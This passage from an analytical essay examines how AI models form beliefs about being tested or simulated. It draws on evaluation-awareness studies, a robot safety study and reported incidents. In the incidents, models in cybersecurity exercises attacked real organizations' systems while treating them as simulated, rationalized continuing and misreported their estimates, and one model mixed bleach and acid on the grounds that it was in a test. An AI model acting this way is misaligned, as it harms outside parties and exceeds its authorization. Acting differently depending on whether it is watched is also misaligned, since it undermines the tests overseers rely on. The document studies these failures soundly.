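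To look for a common cause, the tester can change the cup's position in the simulator and check whether the image, the gripper signal and later images all change together. A physics engine should pass this test easily. If the simulator fails, D is in something like the chaos case, where there is no single thing for its belief to be about. An interpretationist might still find some pattern in the input that made the belief true, but the interpretation would be strained. Passing doesn't prove that there is a cup, because a machine that stores only past actions and inputs might also pass. Changing that record could change both what D sees and what D feels.

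In the disclosure test, the tester tells an agent that its surroundings are simulated and sees whether it stops believing in the cup or only changes its view of what cups are made of. Agent D is a better subject than Agent B, whose answer would probably reflect the human writing it learned from. The test needs comparisons, so the tester could tell one copy of D that cups are mostly empty space, another that the cup is a hologram, and a third that the kitchen is simulated. If the copies told about the hologram and the simulation stop believing in the cup, but the copy told about the empty space does not, this suggests that D's idea of a cup excludes simulated ones.

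That would still be weaker evidence than a failure about hidden things. On a strictly causal theory, D's word refers to whatever regularly caused D to use it, so what D says after the disclosure doesn't matter. D could also be making a philosophical mistake, as Chalmers thinks people do when they conclude that there would be no tables in a matrix. It is better to ask D beforehand what it would say if the kitchen turned out to be simulated, since the news itself might change how it uses the word. The test hardly works for agents without language, such as A, because an agent that no longer believed in the cup might keep reaching for it if its task required it to.

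Telling a model that its surroundings are simulated can also change its answers for reasons unrelated to the objects it is asked about. The model may conclude that somebody is testing it and answer differently because of that.

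## Beliefs about whether the surroundings are simulated

An AI system can be right about a cup in its kitchen and wrong about whether the kitchen is simulated, or the reverse. Tests of its beliefs about objects in the kitchen therefore don't measure its beliefs about whether the kitchen is simulated.

A single score for an agent's beliefs about what is in its surroundings and its belief about whether they are simulated would barely reflect the second. If Agent D is right about 90 of 100 things in the kitchen and wrong about the simulation, counting that mistake lowers its score only from 90 to 89.1 percent. Yet the belief can affect behavior, since an agent that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid.

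Status beliefs can be about whether the system is being tested, whether its surroundings are simulated, or whether real systems are involved. A robot can be tested in a physical kitchen staffed by actors, with no simulation. When a robot policy practices overnight in a simulator, perhaps nobody is testing it. An exercise can also include a real company's computers, if the company has agreed to take part. The question "Is this real?" is therefore too vague to score unless the tester specifies which of these it is about.

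### Identical copies

Suppose an engineer runs 99 copies of Agent B in simulated kitchens and one copy that controls a physical robot, and gives all 100 exactly the same input. If their processing involves no randomness, the copies will reach the same internal state and give the same answer. If that answer is "I am in a simulation", 99 copies are right and one is wrong. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two situations. If the copies know how the engineer set things up, their best estimate of the chance that they are simulated is 99 percent.

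*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* describes a more complicated case. Two agents are about to play a game, but first they watch a simulation of themselves playing it. The simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so on. Each attempt to start another simulation has a fixed chance p, say 1 percent, to fail, which ends the chain. Each agent sees the simulations below it but can't see whether there are any above.

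Suppose an agent has watched k simulations. The expected number of pairs of agents that watch exactly k is (1 − p)^k, and the expected number of real pairs that do so is p(1 − p)^k. If the agent counts every pair equally, the chance that it is real is

P(real | k) = p(1 − p)^k / (1 − p)^k = p.

An agent that has watched three simulations and an agent that has watched 300 should therefore both put the chance of being real at 1 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether to count copies equally in such cases. The best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, about a woman who may wake up twice without remembering the first time.

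An AI system that is unsure whether its surroundings are simulated may already understand the world and be unsure only of its own place in it. This differs from a person's uncertainty about living in a simulation, because a person who discovered that they lived in one would have to change their view of the world itself.

In practice, a simulation rarely matches the real thing exactly. The fruit looks waxy, or the emails are too tidy. An agent can use such cues as evidence, but noticing a cue is not the same as believing that one is in a test. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a test, and a certain cue appears in 60 percent of tests and 2 percent of other conversations. When the cue appears, the chance of a test is

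0.6 × 0.001 / (0.6 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.03.

An agent could notice this cue every time and still have good reason to think that it was talking to an ordinary user.

### Telling test prompts from ordinary ones

Researchers usually call it "evaluation awareness" when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it inside six models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, then scored other prompts by how far the resulting activity lay along it.

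They then compared 100 prompts from people's conversations with chatbots to 100 from a test of honesty, and repeated this with ten different samples. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to prompts from the honesty test, and another language model judged that at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no awareness of a test. Prompts with more test-like scores were hardly more likely to produce answers that showed awareness. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no stronger than for a random direction. Yet when the researchers pushed a model's activity toward the test end of the direction, its answers mentioned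 tests more often.

These results show that the models contain information about the type of prompt they receive. This information goes beyond the prompt's subject, because the direction came from statements about evaluators but still worked on prompts without such statements. However, an honesty test and a casual chat differ in many ways, and a model could detect the difference without concluding anything about its own situation.

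Scoring the models' answers against the labels "test" and "deployment" is also a problem, because the labels describe where each prompt's text came from rather than the situation of the model reading it. Heidari and colleagues sent both kinds of prompt as part of an experiment, so a model that believed it was in a test would have been right every time.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests, and asked up to five questions about each. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. But 11.25 percent of the variation in how test-like the ordinary transcripts seemed was explained by which model had written them. Every judge found the ones by Claude models the most natural. Li and colleagues say they measure an ability, not whether a model considers the question unprompted.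 A person can likewise recognize an exam question in a book without believing that they are sitting an exam.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied whether models can tell simulated sessions from real ones and whether they remark, unprompted, that a session may be simulated. They had models work as coding assistants inside an AI company, while another language model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's actions. For ordinary coding tasks, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated session when given one simulated and one real, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. The models did much better when the simulated session gave the assistant an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

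In those sabotage scenarios, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent.

Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion about the task, such as thinking that a request is too strange to be genuine, from suspicion about the environment, such as noticing that a file looks made up. Only the second is a reaction to the simulation. If a real employee made the same strange request, the model would probably be just as suspicious, wrongly. The models' difficulty with ordinary tasks suggests that much of their success in the sabotage scenarios came from suspicion about the task.

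A model may also suspect a test after being told that there isn't one. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they were in ordinary use, then asked them whether this was so. The models still answered "evaluation" in 15 to 55 percent of cases. Baek and colleagues take this to mean that the models didn't really believe the statement. If so, the models were right, because it was false. But they answered "evaluation" 13 to 27 percentage points more often when the text was in the style of an AI researcher than when it was in an ordinary style. Both kinds of text were part of the experiment, so the models seem to have been responding to the style rather than to their actual situation.

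### Simulated deployments

A tester can avoid many of these cues by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between OpenAI's users and an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a newer model write the next reply. They compared these replies with the newer model's behavior after its release. The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.2, and about 1.3 million conversations.

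Evaluation awareness was about as common in the simulated deployments as in real traffic, and far less common than in traditional tests. This is useful for the testers, but it means the models were often wrong about whether their surroundings were simulated. A model that believes it is answering a user is right in real traffic but wrong in the simulated deployment, where the user left long ago and will never see the reply. This is close to the case of the identical copies, since the model has almost no evidence of which situation it is in.

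The match isn't perfect, particularly when the model uses tools. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would cheat in a way they call calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real environment. Models can therefore behave differently in the two environments without mentioning a test, and perhaps without any belief about one.

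A low rate of evaluation awareness also doesn't show that a model believes its user is real, because the model may have no belief either way. People seldom think about whether their surroundings are real, and a model answering a tax question may not either.

### The robot study SayDo

Agents with simulated bodies are closer to the systems in the kitchen. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. In one task, a colleague asks the robot to make a buffer solution from two bottles, which turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each of the 11 tasks came in six versions. In four, the model gave a single answer, for example to a question about what a robot should do. In the other two, it controlled a robot step by step in a closed loop, once through text and once through a simulated arm with camera images.

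In hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19 percent of the single-answer episodes and 6 percent of the closed-loop ones. Most of the episodes with signs of suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were obviously not photographs.

The other 94 percent of closed-loop episodes didn't necessarily involve a belief that the laboratory was real. Alt could read complete reasoning for only three of the models. Claude Fable 5.2 supplied summaries, which contained no sign of suspicion, and the two GPT models rarely supplied anything. Alt also notes that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

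The study shows that a model can correctly identify a hazard while also correctly believing that its surroundings are simulated. In 73 percent of the episodes where a model did something unsafe, it had pointed out the hazard first. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked out that pouring one liquid into another would release chlorine gas. The simulator tags each liquid with the substance it represents, so a program could confirm that the model had identified the mixture. The model also wrote, correctly, that it was in a simulated evaluation. It then decided that it was probably supposed to pour the liquid as part of the test, and did so.

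Models generally acted more cautiously when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of those where it didn't. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it more careful, because the most obvious hazards may also have looked the most like tests.

### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

An agent can also mistake the real world for a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases of this error in its Claude models. They happened in cybersecurity exercises where a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find information hidden on another machine. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises.

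Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, a model gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. These six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model and organization. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. After finding that incident, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

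| Model | Runs | Did it say the systems were real? | Did it treat them as part of the exercise? | Did it stop when it saw they were real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Yes, eventually | Yes | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Briefly, then called them simulated | Yes | No |
| Internal research model | 1 | Only near the end | Yes, until then | Yes |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It never called them simulated | Yes, almost throughout | It never settled that they were outsiders' systems |

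The models all falsely believed that the systems they had reached were part of the exercise. Only Mythos 5 and the research model also said that the internet around them was simulated. The models were in fact in a test, and asking them only whether they thought so would not have revealed this difference between them.

Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its instructions. When Anthropic later paused one of the runs at various points and asked whether this was a real operating company, the model said yes 89 percent of the time. It said 75 percent of the time that it had permission to be there. It seems to have assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organizers. Further evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behavior, but signs that the model lacked permission made it much less likely to continue.

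Many of the model's other beliefs were probably true. It counted 433 users in the company's records and called them real people, but it mistakenly thought that someone had added one of them for the exercise. Agent B would make much the same mistake if it believed a real company's files were part of a test like the Tallowmere one.

Mythos 5 made the more surprising mistake of taking the real internet for a simulation. Early in its run, it planned to publish harmful software on a public site, and reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When outsiders' real machines ran the software, the model took them for scripted actors. This is the opposite of the mistake an agent in a simulation may make when it credits a scripted shopkeeper with a mind.

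### What Mythos 5 believed

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* sums up the incidents by saying the environment accidentally lied to the models and they believed it. Anthropic's July report took much the same view. By September, the company thought it had been wrong to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said it believed.

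Fresh copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the results of the model's actions in an earlier run, one at a time, and judged that 79 percent of them probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly treated the evidence as real after only about 1 percent of its actions, called the results simulated after 72 percent, and did not address the question after the rest. Anthropic concludes that the model could recognize the evidence but interpreted it in a biased way.

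Part of this gap may have been reasonable, because the fresh copies had not read the instructions saying that everything was simulated. Someone with good reason to expect a realistic simulation should give less weight to realistic details, since a good simulation would contain them too. Agent C can likewise be rational to trust what it sees just after the switch. But this excuse weakens as the evidence gets harder to fake, and Mythos 5 never checked systematically.

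The model's answers also changed for reasons that had nothing to do with the evidence. When researchers interrupted the run and asked about possible effects on the real world, the share of answers in which the model admitted them peaked at about 88 percent, soon after it settled on its plan, and later fell almost to zero. The model admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note, and 13 percent of the time when they didn't.

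If a belief is something that guides action, the best test of the model's beliefs is an experiment that changed the evidence just before it committed to the plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. The model gave up that route every time only when it was given an unmistakable statement that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

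The model may still have thought a simulation more likely and acted on that belief. Or it may not have cared much whether the internet was real as long as it could finish the task, and called it simulated to justify continuing. The second interpretation fits the private notes better, but the experiments don't rule out the first.

Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the description indicated that something was real. This is weak evidence of hidden doubt, because the descriptions sometimes include made-up details.

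A researcher asked the model for the probability that the target was real, and it said 5 percent. Asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent, or less. Even if 5 percent was its honest estimate, that would have been a strong reason to stop. Suppose 20 copies of a model get identical input, 19 in an exercise and one on the real internet. They all make the same decision, so if each goes ahead because it is probably in the exercise, the copy on the real internet does too, and hurts somebody.

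### The model that stopped

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It mistook other people's machines for those of competitors in the exercise. Much later, it recognized the name of a real company, declared that the company was outside the exercise, and stopped attacking it. Anthropic's July report treated this as an encouraging sign.

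The September experiments make the model's stopping look more like luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. If it had the same 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.945^20 ≈ 0.68. But if the reasoning that led it to continue persisted, it might never stop.

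Yet what this model concluded about reality clearly affected what it did. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one. It always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when the statement said that everything was simulated. This is much better evidence of a working belief about whether the surroundings are simulated than anything a probe found in the six open models, because changing the conclusion changed the behavior.

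A model's belief that its surroundings are simulated and its belief that it is being tested need separate scores, because it can hold both at once and they may affect its behavior in opposite ways. In SayDo, the models that could be checked behaved more safely when they suspected a test, perhaps because they thought somebody was judging them. In the cybersecurity exercises, the thought that nothing was real made harmful actions seem acceptable.

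Anthropic has since built simulated versions of these exercises to see whether other models make the same mistake. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they said their surroundings were fake. The surroundings were fake, so this belief was true. The runs can show what a model does when it believes it is in a simulation, but not how often it would wrongly believe this on the real internet.
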